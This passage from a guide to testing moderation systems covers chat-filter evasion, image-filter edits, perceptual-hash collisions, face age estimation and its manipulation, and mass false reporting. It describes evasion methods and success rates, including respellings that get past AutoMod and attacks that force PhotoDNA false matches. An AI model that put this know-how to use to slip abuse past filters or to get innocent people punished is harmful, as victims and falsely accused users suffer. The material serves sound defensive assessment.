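*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, which screens viewers' chat messages on the live-streaming platform Twitch. Each streamer can set its strictness. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets to private streams they had created. With its discrimination filters at their strictest, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments. In the two datasets of implicit hate, which works through stereotypes and insinuation, it flagged 6% to 7%.

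Most of these messages got past AutoMod without any new disguise. To find out why, the researchers took 110 offensive messages without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then flagged all 110. The researchers also had a language model write harmless statements using 20 sensitive expressions, for instance to educate or encourage people. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses.

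A filter that depends on particular words misses hateful text that avoids them and blocks people who have a good reason to use them. An evasion test alone would not have found the wrongful blocking.

Disguising the words also helped senders evade the filter. AutoMod flagged every message that contained one of 50 sensitive expressions in plain form. It flagged only 42% when a language model had respelled the expression by sound, and 4% when the model had masked some of the letters. For one kind of change, it flagged none. Shukla and colleagues say the changes preserve meaning, but they do not report checking this with readers, so some of the disguised expressions may have been hard to understand.

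Seven open language models given Twitch's guidelines caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages in a sample with equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones, while AutoMod caught 24%. The messages in that test were fixed, though, and the results in *EvoHarmBench* show how far such a lead might shrink once people can retry.

Testing the live service also exposed safeguards that a test of the model would have missed. Some messages vanished before they reached AutoMod, and the researchers suspect that a separate platform-wide filter removed them. This happened to 54.8% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender. Twitch also kept banning the test accounts, even though they stayed within its limit on message rates, so the researchers had to create about 30. The bans did not stop the researchers, but each new account needed a verified phone number and email address, which might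 deter someone with a passing grudge more than a spammer.

### A protocol for testing

The sample should come from the platform's own traffic and include harmful posts that the filter caught, posts that users reported later, and posts that reviewers found by reading at random. Using only reported posts would repeat the selection problem in *EvoHarmBench*. Near-identical posts should be grouped, with a cap on the size of each group, so that one spam campaign doesn't dominate the result. Harmless posts on the same subjects should go through the same filter, including some with sensitive words or respellings.

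About 200 unrelated harmful posts per category are enough for a first estimate. If half get through the filter, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 14 points for 50 posts.

The threat model sets the number of attempts and the feedback, so the tester sees scores or written reasons only if real users do. The tester should record whether each attempt succeeds, so that the operator can estimate the effect of allowing fewer attempts. It is also worth preparing some rewrites against a different filter and submitting each one once, to represent people who practise elsewhere.

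Where possible, testers should send the attempts through the whole service, in a closed channel and with the operator's consent, and record which layer stopped each one. People who know the community should write some of the rewrites. A language model can produce them in large numbers, but the tester has to count its refusals separately, because a refusal to write a rewrite doesn't test the filter.

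Two people should then read each rewrite that passed, without seeing the original. Wang and colleagues did something similar with single altered characters, and their two readers identified the source character 99% of the time. The readers should belong to the post's intended audience, since slang obvious to a fifteen-year-old may mean nothing to a professional reviewer. Mixing in harmless posts keeps the readers from assuming that every post is harmful. A third person can settle disagreements.

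A language model can sort the rewrites first, but its labels should not be final. Becker and colleagues tested one on 900 generated texts and found that it agreed with human labels on 87.6%. It labeled 58 harmless texts as hateful and 19 hateful texts as harmless. In an evasion test, a model with that tendency would count rewrites that were no longer harmful as successful evasions. On an older collection of texts, the model they tested was also less reliable for texts about Asian or Black people than for texts about Christians.

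The results should stay separate for each category of harm. The following figures are invented, for a chat filter that faces ten attempts per post:

| Category | Harmful posts | Caught at first | Passed within ten attempts | Passed and still understood | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 200 | 180 | 72 | 54 | 30% |
| Sexual solicitation | 200 | 160 | 120 | 112 | 70% |
| Spam | 200 | 190 | 133 | 114 | 60% |

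Without the readers, the rate for threats would have been 40%. Pooling the three categories would give a rate of 53% and hide the filter's weakness against sexual solicitation. The results should also include the 40 solicitations the filter missed at the start, alongside the share of harmless posts it blocked.

Each table needs the date, the filter's version and settings, the number of attempts, the feedback the tester saw, and a description of who or what did the rewriting. The wordings that got past the filter should go only to the people who maintain it.

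## Testing image filters, image matching and age checks

A platform may run two easily confused checks on an uploaded picture. A learned filter classifies what the picture shows, and another program compares it with a list of known forbidden pictures. Some platforms also have users look into a camera so that a model can estimate their age. These systems make different kinds of mistakes, so a good test result for one is little evidence that the others work.

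| Task | What the system decides | What evasion means |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a new image | Whether the picture shows something the rules forbid | The filter passes an altered picture that it would have flagged in its original form |
| Matching a known image | Whether the picture is a copy of one on the list | A copy no longer matches, although a person would call it the same picture |
| Estimating age | Whether the person looks old enough | The system takes a child for someone over the limit |

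*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on scanning the contents of people's phones, explains the difference between judging and matching. A learned filter can detect new images of the type it was trained to recognise, while matching finds only exact or slightly altered copies of pictures on a list. If a man posts an intimate picture of his former partner that nobody has reported before, matching will miss it even if he hasn't altered it. An assessor should record this as a gap in coverage, because making the matching harder to fool would not fix it.

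### Ordinary edits against image filters

Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to commercial image filters, using seven edits that anyone can make with common software. Three of the edits are fixed, and the strength of the other four can be adjusted.

The researchers compared the three services on 1,000 pornographic images, because all three cover pornography. Attack success rates for the fixed edits ranged from 0.81% to 43.97%. Eight of the nine combinations of edit and service stayed below 9%, so someone who tested only one or two edits would probably have missed the one serious weakness.

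As before, these rates exclude images that the service passed before any edit. The exclusion changed the rate far more in a larger test, which the researchers ran only on OpenAI's service because it is free to use. The service passed 2,306 of 3,010 unedited images from UnsafeBench, a public collection for testing image filters. The most effective fixed edit got 34.66% of the other 704 through. Counting the 2,306 as successes too would have raised the rate to about 85%.

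For the adjustable edits, the similarity limit that keeps ruined pictures from counting as successes is a minimum score on MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity). MS-SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the original and edited pictures, at several levels of detail, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. The researchers calculated the success rate using the most strongly edited version of each image that still scored at or above the limit.

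With a limit of 0.6, one of the adjustable edits succeeded on 30% to 46% of the flagged pornographic images, depending on the service. A score of 0.6 does not guarantee that a viewer could tell what the picture shows. If the edit damages the part that matters, the picture may be useless to the adversary. A change that affects the whole picture evenly may lower the score but leave everything clear.

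The fixed edits had no similarity limit. Alecci and colleagues say that the content stays recognisable, but they describe no check with human viewers. An assessor who repeats the test should have two people check whether the content is still recognisable in each image that passed, as with reworded posts.

### Differences between types of harm

OpenAI's filter was much more robust on pornography than on other material. The fixed edits succeeded on 1.3% to 8.1% of the pornographic images it had flagged, and on 16.3% to 34.7% of the flagged UnsafeBench images. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the filter, followed by sexual images, and violent images were the hardest at most similarity limits. A platform worried about teenagers seeing self-harm should therefore not rely on a vendor's robustness figure for pornography.

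Alecci and colleagues also tested 11,605 memes from a collection made for research on hate. The filter flagged only 1,337 of them, and the fixed edits succeeded with 13.6% to 21.5% of those. These results are weak evidence about hateful memes because, according to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm but checks only text for hate. The filter presumably flagged the 1,337 memes for violence or sexual content. The researchers left categories that the service doesn't check in images out of their UnsafeBench test, but they still included the memes.

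Each of these rates describes a single edit. Someone who tries several edits will succeed at least as often as with the best one alone, and perhaps much more often. For the former partner in the invented image-sharing service, the tester should therefore report the share of pictures that passed on at least one attempt. For the seller of pornography, the tester should also combine edits and reuse successful ones on later pictures. The tester also needs to apply the same edits to harmless pictures, including medical ones that a health educator might post. Alecci and colleagues measured only changes from "unsafe" to "safe", so their results cannot show whether a filter less affected by edits would also block more innocent pictures.

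Some content moderation now uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that image changes optimised on public models can mislead commercial ones. If a filter relies on a vision-language model, the assessor should therefore include optimised attacks in the threat model, even if the vendor has never released a copy.

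### How image matching works

A platform that wants to recognise known forbidden pictures keeps a hash of each one, a short code that a program computes from the file. It usually cannot keep copies of all the pictures, because storage is expensive and possessing some of them is a crime.

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes gradually, so that similar-looking pictures get similar codes. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a guide from the UK regulator for online safety, works through a simple version:

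1. Turn the picture grey and shrink it.
2. Divide it into a grid of 5 by 5 squares and average the brightness of each square.
3. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average of all the squares, and 0 for each of the others.
4. Join the digits into a string of 25 bits.

To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions at which their strings differ, which gives the Hamming distance. It declares a match when the distance is no greater than a threshold *T*:

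*d*(*h*(upload), *h*(listed picture)) ≤ *T*

Here *h* is the hash function and *d* is the distance. Take an invented system with 12-bit hashes and a listed picture whose hash is 0110 1001 1100:

| Upload | Hash | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture, saved again | 0110 1001 1101 | 1 |
| An unrelated picture with a similar layout | 0100 1101 1000 | 3 |
| An altered copy | 0111 1000 0101 | 4 |
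| Another unrelated picture | 1010 0101 1010 | 6 |

With *T* = 2, the system matches the saved copy but misses the altered one. Raising *T* to 4 matches both copies, but also an unrelated picture. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the altered copy is further from the original than the unrelated picture is.

Real hashes are longer, which separates copies from unrelated pictures more clearly. PDQ, a hash that Meta developed and published in 2019, has 256 bits. Some newer systems use a learned model to compute the hash. All of them still need a threshold, and some overlap between copies and unrelated pictures always remains. *MONET* (2026), a large image collection, used a 64-bit hash called pHash to remove duplicates. Loosening the threshold increasingly grouped real copies with unrelated pictures that shared a broad layout. Such accidental matches, and harmless pictures that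 someone has designed to match, can get an innocent user into trouble.

### Published tests of image matching

Researchers have known for years that people can deliberately evade image matching. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) studied NeuralHash, a learned hash Apple developed to detect child abuse imagery, and concluded that it was not robust to evasion. A year later, Ofcom accepted that laboratory attacks on perceptual hashes worked, but said there was little evidence of how well they would scale to real services. Many of the attacks required a copy of the hash function or knowledge of at least one listed picture. Ofcom also noted that keeping the system secret makes attacks harder but stops outsiders from finding and fixing its ordinary errors.

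The more recent *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight learned hashes on three image collections and found that success depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge of the system succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for one who could not see inside the hash model. The paper's proposed defence cut these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%.

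The defence has two parts. When a picture arrives, the system compares it many times with small random variations and takes the majority result, so a single lucky comparison can't decide the outcome. The platform also alters each picture imperceptibly before publishing it, which makes later copies easier to recognise. This alteration helps a photographer trace stolen work, but it doesn't help a victim whose former partner already has the unaltered original. The published success rates assume both parts are in use, so they probably overstate the protection for intimate images.

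Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an upload can break a match. The guarantee covers only pixel changes whose combined size is below a set limit. It does not extend to ordinary edits, which they tested separately. The defence made some hashes worse at recognising copies with ordinary edits. They did not apply it to older hashes with hand-written rules, such as PDQ or Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

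*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (October 2026) includes those older hashes in a benchmark of methods for tracing altered media back to a registered original. At a threshold that allowed one false match in ten million comparisons, PDQ scored 0.495 for retrieving images across all the alterations tested, and pHash scored 0.373. The images showed products for sale, and the scores depend on the mix of alterations, so they do not predict how often a live platform would miss a copy. They do suggest that matching misses many altered copies when the operator sets a strict threshold.

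An operator has good reason to set a strict matching threshold. The invented image-sharing service receives 1,000,000 uploads a day. If its list held 100,000 hashes, it would make 100 billion comparisons a day, and one false match in every ten million comparisons would mean 10,000 false matches daily. Loosening the threshold to catch more altered copies would add to that number, and either people would have to review the extra matches or the service would remove innocent pictures.

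### Current UK rules and a safe way to test

In May 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. It said a service's hash list should be at least as good as that of StopNCII.org, which holds hashes of pictures that victims have submitted. The measure took effect on 30 September. According to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites.

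Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommends that providers balance precision, the share of matches that are correct, against recall, the share of copies the system catches. Providers should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how they set it. They should take three matters into account, two of which concern false matches, while the third is the service's risk of harm. None requires a provider to measure how many copies it misses.

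Moderators can't fill that gap through their daily work, because they see the matches and not the copies that failed to match. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of duplicates among 3D medical images, labelled 1,000 pairs within the distance threshold and 4,000 beyond it. Duplicates made up 99% of the pairs within the threshold, but also about a quarter of those beyond it. Checking only the matches would have made the system look nearly perfect. The one-quarter figure does not apply to all unmatched images, because the study compared each image only with its closest candidate, but missed copies are most likely to be found in those pairs.

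An assessor can do the same without handling illegal or intimate material. Ofcom describes perceptual hashing as content agnostic, meaning the calculation does not depend on what the picture shows. The assessor can therefore put harmless photographs on a separate test list, upload copies with the changes that ordinary sharing makes, and count how many the system matches. The assessor should also test unrelated photographs at the same threshold. If the operator uses the hash to detect child abuse imagery, detailed results about missed copies should go only to the operator and the organisation that maintains the hash list.

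### How a face becomes an age check

Since July 2025, UK law has required services that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. The most common methods are estimating age from a face and matching a face to an identity document, according to *Online Safety*, a review of Ofcom's findings by the law firm RPC.

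Age estimation produces a number, so the operator has to choose a threshold here too. Many services set it above the legal limit and call it a challenge age. Anyone whose estimate falls below the challenge age has to prove their age in another way.

Suppose a model's estimates scatter around each person's true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.7 years, which gives an average error of about three years. Suppose also that some manipulation makes a 16-year-old look four years older to the model. With these invented figures, the share of people who pass on the estimate alone would be:

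| Person | Passes at a threshold of 18 | Passes at a challenge age of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-year-old | 29% | Under 1% |
| 16-year-old after manipulation | 71% | 9% |
| 20-year-old | 71% | 9% |
| 30-year-old | Nearly 100% | 91% |

At a threshold of 18, ordinary error alone lets through more than a quarter of 16-year-olds. The higher threshold prevents most of these errors and blocks much of the manipulation, but it also requires 91% of 20-year-olds to find a document or use some other method. After the manipulation, the 16-year-old has the same chance of passing as the 20-year-old, because the model uses only apparent age.

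An average error of three years is realistic for good software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests age-estimation software from many companies, found in 2014 that the most accurate program had an average error of 4.3 years. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, reported an average error of 2.94 years on 283,000 images for a model designed for enrolment in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. When they set the model to wrongly accept 1% of people at the 18-year threshold, it wrongly rejected 0.4%. However, the test set covered a wide range of ages, and a model can easily tell a five-year-old from an adult, so results for 16- and 17-year-olds alone would probably be worse.

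Assessments of an age check should therefore keep error rates separate for each age. NIST's *daon 001*, a results page for one company's software, defines the false positive rate as the share of people of a given age below the threshold whom the software estimates to be at or above it. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 in NIST's results of 15 May 2026 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. None of these figures measures accuracy when a child is trying to look older.

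### Children who try to look older

One parent said that their 12-year-old son had drawn on a moustache to pass an age check, according to a second-hand account in a CyberMaterial newsletter, *UK Online Safety Act effectiveness*. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether such tricks work in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*. They digitally made four cosmetic changes, including adding a moustache, to photographs of children from three public collections. Seven models estimated each child's age before and after every change, with a threshold of 13. The researchers call the attack success rate the "flip rate".

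The moustache had little effect, with an average flip rate of 2.5% across the models and collections. The most effective of the four changes averaged 20.8%. Its highest rate, 61%, came from a model that normally examines the body as well as the face, but the researchers ran it on faces alone because the collections contained nothing else. Among the other six models, the highest flip rate for any change was 39.5%.

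Average error predicted these results poorly. On one collection, three models had average errors of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.3 years, but the most effective change flipped 7%, 19% and 37% of their correct decisions, respectively. A buyer who treated the three average errors as equal could therefore have chosen a model that children fool five times as often as another.

Some of the models did badly even on unaltered pictures. In the same collection, whose children were aged 6 to 12, the weakest model judged 32% of them to be 13 or older, and the strongest 2%. Several changes also made some models more likely to recognise a child correctly, so a net change in accuracy would again have hidden part of the manipulation's effect. All four changes affected girls more than boys, and one affected Indian children more than others, so an assessor should report results by group as well as by age.

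Sarridis and colleagues tested openly available models, not the commercial products that UK services buy. They also drew the changes onto still photographs, whereas a child would have to apply them by hand and then face a camera, so their rates may be too high for a live check. But many of the children in the collections were far below the age threshold. Those most likely to try are probably just under it and need a much smaller increase in their estimated age.

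### What happened after UK checks began

The best-documented age-check failure in the UK involved AVS Group, a company with 18 pornography sites, which Ofcom fined £1 million for inadequate checks. AVS had asked users to upload a photograph, and the law firm Slaughter and May writes in *Lessons in online safety* that Ofcom found children could get round this too easily. The system lacked liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Age verification without liveness nets Belize porn site operator 1M Ofcom fine*. Even an age model that estimated ages perfectly could admit a child, because the face in the photograph may belong to somebody else. Testing only the age model on photographs, as Sarridis and colleagues did, would not reveal this problem.

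Nobody has a reliable count of how often children get past the checks. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 32 services completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Ofcom says that circumvention "appears low" but warns that children may not report it. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* cites an Ofcom survey in which 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check and 16% thought they could. The same survey found that services had asked only 51% of children aged 8 to 17 to prove their age. If the 5% is a share of all the children surveyed, the rate among those who faced a check would be closer to 10%.

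Most children who want to see pornography have easier options than disguising themselves. Ofcom reports that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no age checks, and that children could find these services through search engines. Some of those sites gained visitors while sites with checks lost them. A low rate of evasion at a well-defended site may therefore mean that its check works or that children have gone elsewhere, and the operator cannot tell which from its own logs.

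By July 2026, the ten most popular pornography sites in the UK and most of the top 100 had introduced age checks. Ofcom still found services without liveness detection or a challenge age, and raised this with each of them. Many dating services have begun to improve their checks after hearing from Ofcom, which expects them to add both features. Ofcom is more doubtful about social media companies that infer age from a user's activity, because some of their systems may have failed to identify large numbers of children.

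When the age limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25, an assessor can do much of the testing without children. Adults aged 18 to 24 should fall below the challenge age, so consenting adults in that range can try to look older in front of the real camera, with liveness detection running. The assessor can then record whether the age model, the liveness check or a later document check stopped each attempt. A smaller test with children, under proper consent and supervision, would still be necessary to check whether the model treats younger faces the same way.

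The UK government plans to bar under-16s from certain social media services from spring 2027, and that limit will be harder to enforce by estimating age from faces. Keeping the same seven-year margin would mean a challenge age of 23. Nearly all 16-year-olds, though legally old enough, would then need another proof of age, and some may have no document to show.

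## Making a filter punish innocent people

Someone who wants to silence another person online can use false triggering to get the platform to do it, through either its filter or its complaints process. The victim may lose their audience, their contacts or years of photographs, and the accusation itself can harm them. Discord, a chat service, has told the US senator Chuck Grassley that it reports child abuse images and the people who share them to NCMEC, the US centre that collects such reports. A false match that got past Discord's reviewers could therefore get an innocent person reported to NCMEC, which could harm them much more than losing an account.

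Other adversaries want to disable the review process. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes false reports meant to harm a particular person from "poison reports", which make it harder for a platform to tell true reports from false ones. If enough poison reports reach the reviewers, real cases have to wait.

### Harmless images built to match a forbidden one

Because image matching compares short codes instead of the pictures themselves, an adversary can make a harmless-looking picture whose code is close to a forbidden picture's, and then get the victim to post or receive it.

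*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* reports forcing false matches for about 90% of the images tested on Apple's NeuralHash. Apple withdrew its plan to scan photographs with NeuralHash, but many platforms use Microsoft's PhotoDNA. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) report attacks that have success rates at or near 100% and take seconds or minutes on a laptop. They warn that someone could easily incriminate a person by sending them a picture that triggers a false match. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

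These success rates measure how often the codes matched, not how often an innocent person would be punished. The adversary also needs to know the code of a picture on the platform's list, and a reviewer who opens the picture the adversary built will see that it is harmless. The attack is therefore most dangerous where the penalty comes before a reviewer has looked at the picture.

An adversary who could add a harmless picture to a filter's hash database could make the filter flag innocent people without having to build anything. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists such additions as a possible attack, so an assessor should ask who can add entries and who checks them.

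Some harmless pictures match even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared PhotoDNA's codes for about 198,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, or 19.6 billion possible pairs. One pair of different pictures matched at the stricter of two settings, and 32 pairs matched at the looser one. The stricter setting missed 24% of the pairs that a person would call the same picture, compared with 18% at the looser setting.

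The hypothetical image-sharing service makes 100 billion comparisons a day. If its pictures resembled those faces, it would get about 5 false matches a day at the stricter setting and about 160 at the looser one. The lower figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single match.

The European Commission has repeated a much lower estimate for PhotoDNA, of no more than one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's developers, which does not explain how he arrived at it. If the estimate is per comparison, their stricter result of one in 19.6 billion is fairly close. If it is per uploaded picture, it is far too low, since 5 false matches in a million uploads is one in 200,000. An assessor who receives a figure like this from a vendor should ask whether it is per comparison or per uploaded picture.

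### Coordinated false reports

Most harassers don't need to build an image that triggers the filter, because they can file a false report instead. Platforms and journalists have documented false reports for years, while the evidence for built images comes from laboratories.

In December 2021, Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other government critics to get them taken off Facebook. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, says that the network's members, mostly using real and duplicate accounts, submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets. He does not say how many targets lost their accounts. According to BusinessWorld, the company had already removed a separate Vietnamese group called E47 in July 2021, whose members reported posts they disliked. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked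 fake account networks* (2023) describes a network linked to the Bolivian government and ruling party that combined fake accounts with mass reporting of the opposition.

A few false copyright complaints can be enough to get a news outlet removed from a platform. In the summer of 2026, YouTube took down the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after three accounts claimed copyright in three of its videos, including one about a politician's wife and her luxury handbags. A reporter posing as a customer contacted one of the claimants, who said his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000 for such work. After she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his claims for $380 a video. OCCRP's *'I terminated this channel'* (2026) also reports that Facebook removed Monitori's page days later over another bogus claim. Both platforms restored what they had removed. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher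 at Citizen Lab in Toronto, told OCCRP that copyright claims are hard to fight because the accused has to disprove them.

Private grudges also create demand for false reports. ProPublica found that jilted lovers, jealous friends and business rivals were hiring a man who used them to get Instagram accounts banned. Meta has sued the operator of another such business, Unlocked 4 Life. It alleges that Instagram disabled accounts on the day he submitted misleading reports, and in some cases reinstated them the same day, according to Court Watch's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*. The operator said on a podcast that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep access to their accounts. A court has yet to test much of this, and the operator had reason to exaggerate because he was advertising his services.

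None of these reports establishes how much of each decision a learned system made. Removing a user's account within hours suggests automation, but a hurried human reviewer could remove one just as quickly.

Some evidence suggests that most people report honestly. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared the number of reports that Yahoo Answers users made and received with the number that the site validated. The two were highly correlated, and the paper concludes that users in general did not exploit the reporting system. However, a false report that fooled the site would count as valid, and a campaign against a handful of people would barely affect a correlation across the whole site. Meta still lists mass reporting among the threats it acts against, but its definition doesn't include how many attempts succeed.

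Reports may also have effects that the victim can't see. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* describes a user whose posts stopped appearing in Instagram's "explore" tab after someone reported her. This was one person's experiment, and something else may have caused the change.

### Discord's wrongful bans in 2026

A software fault, not an attack, caused Discord to wrongly ban more than 8,000 accounts over harmless images between May and early July 2026.

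Discord's co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy wrote that the fault had banned about 200 users over grid-like images in one weekend, and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images. According to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), the company's thread put the earlier group at 8,200, in addition to the weekend's 200. The total is therefore between 8,200 and 8,400.

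Discord explained that it compares uploads with known harmful material, which can produce false matches. The system should only pause a user's uploads while staff review a match, but a fault turned the pause into a ban and kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the account.

An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), describes the flags as "bypassing human review", but Discord said that people reviewed the images and reached the right answer, which the software ignored. The difference matters to an assessor because hiring more reviewers, which would help if reviews were being missed, would not have prevented these bans. Discord also said that staff always review a match before the company takes any action, which doesn't fit with its description of bans that began before the review ended.

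Many users believed that Discord's system treated any square grid as forbidden. Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026) reports that one user said Discord had permanently suspended them for child abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) relays a Reddit user's suggestion that perceptual hashing was responsible. That is plausible, because *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) cites earlier work that found patterned images to be a weakness of pHash, and *MONET* found unrelated pictures of horizontal stripes whose pHash codes differed by only one bit.

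But Discord has not confirmed the grid theory, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say Discord uses PhotoDNA, which works differently from pHash. Grids also would not explain most of the bans, since Vishnevskiy mentioned them only for the 200 bans that weekend.

While the fault lasted, someone hostile who knew of one harmless picture that matched could have got a person banned by persuading them to post it. A reviewer who recognised the mistake could not have undone the damage, and a popular picture would have harmed more people. An earlier incident also appears to have been unplanned. According to TechIssuesToday, an announcement from the game Marvel Rivals set off Discord's child-safety filters and caused a wave of bans.

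Discord's overall figures would have given little warning of the fault. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bans affected about 0.004% of them. Counting the accounts that staff had cleared but that remained banned would have exposed the fault within days, because there should have been none. Discord says it has now restored every affected account, but Windows Central reports that a community note on the company's post disputes this.

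### Why half of all flags can be wrong

Even a filter that rarely flags a harmless picture can produce mostly wrong flags, because harmless pictures are so much more common. Suppose that 1,000 of the image-sharing service's 1,000,000 daily uploads are harmful and that its filter catches 950 of them. The other 999,000 uploads are harmless, and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of those:

999,000 × 0.001 = 999 wrong flags

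950 ÷ (950 + 999) = 48.7% of flags correct

Fewer than half of the filter's flags are correct, even though it catches 95% of the harmful pictures and passes 99.9% of the harmless ones. If the service automatically punished users for every flag, it would punish them for harmless pictures more often than for harmful ones.

The false-positive rate is therefore 0.1% of harmless uploads, but 51.3% of flags are wrong. Companies do not always make clear which of these rates they mean. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's reported false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, but they don't give its denominator. Meta's figure also leaves out anyone who was wrongly flagged and never appealed successfully.

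The share of correct flags changes with the number of harmful uploads and with what an adversary adds:

| Situation | Correct flags or reports | Wrong flags or reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Harmful uploads ten times rarer | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Ordinary day plus 2,000 false reports | 950 | 2,999 | 24% |

The false reports also slow down the reviewers. Suppose they can check 2,000 items a day and usually receive 1,949. If 2,000 false reports also arrive each day, the backlog grows by 1,949 items a day and reaches 5,847 after three days. If the false reports then stop, the team has room for only 51 extra items a day, so it needs almost four months to catch up.

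If the service leaves flagged pictures up during the three-day delay, victims of intimate-image abuse wait that long for removal, whereas hiding the pictures means that innocent users lose theirs for the same period. Reviewing the most serious accusations first helps, but only until the adversary starts making serious ones too.

### What to test

The first measurement is the time from a flag or report to a human decision. An average can hide the longest waits, so the assessor should also report the time within which reviewers handled 95% of cases, separately for each type of accusation. Yahoo Answers validated reports within three days, and mostly within one, but on many services someone who files a false report to hide a news story has achieved their aim if it stays hidden for a day. The assessor should then repeat the measurement with a burst of false reports, on a copy of the service or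 at an agreed time, and keep measuring until the delay returns to normal.

Next, the assessor should check whether the service can reverse its penalties, using test accounts with posts, followers and stored files. The operator penalises each account, a reviewer clears it, and the assessor compares it with its earlier state. Even if the user can log in again, the account may have lost files or may no longer appear in recommendations. Posting the same harmless picture again will show whether the correction prevents a second ban. If the service sends reports to an outside body, the assessor should find out whether the service can withdraw a mistaken report and how long that takes.

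The remaining test is whether one user can get the service to act against another. With the operator's consent, one group of test accounts files false reports against a second group, starting with a single report and adding more until the service acts. Each reporting method needs its own test because the number of reports needed may differ. Three copyright claims brought down Monitori's channel, while the Vietnamese network sent hundreds of complaints. The assessor should record whether the service acted before a person reviewed the reports, and whether it told the target what the accusation was.

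Testers can also use the same accounts to test image matching, with a photograph from a test list of harmless pictures. One account sends the photograph to another in a private message, posts it in a shared group and tags the other account in it. If the second account receives any penalty for a picture that someone else sent, a stranger can trigger that penalty.

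## Testing vehicles, robots and drones in altered surroundings

When an image model labels an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, people tend to conclude that someone has fooled a car, even if no car was tested. For example, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the research, claims that a stop sign with stickers on it "can confuse an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint", but the experiment behind that claim did not use an autonomous vehicle.

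In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and gave pictures of it to a classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures of signs. The classifier assigned the wrong label the researchers wanted to every picture from the laboratory and to 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving vehicle. The classifier did not control the vehicle.

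That was a component test, which covers one model alone. A system test covers the whole machine, from its cameras to its brakes. The two tests can give different results. A car may still stop at a junction when its sign model has failed. It may also stop in the wrong place when all its models have worked, as the taxis did among the cones in Denver.

A classifier is only part of sign recognition, because a detector first has to find the sign in a view of the whole street. Later in 2017, Lu and colleagues tested the altered signs on standard detectors and found that the signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). By the end of that year, Lu had co-written a paper on signs that did fool detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues published another in 2018. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) mentions the dispute and adds that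 attacks that work on digital images often fail on physical objects.

### Stickers against four production cars

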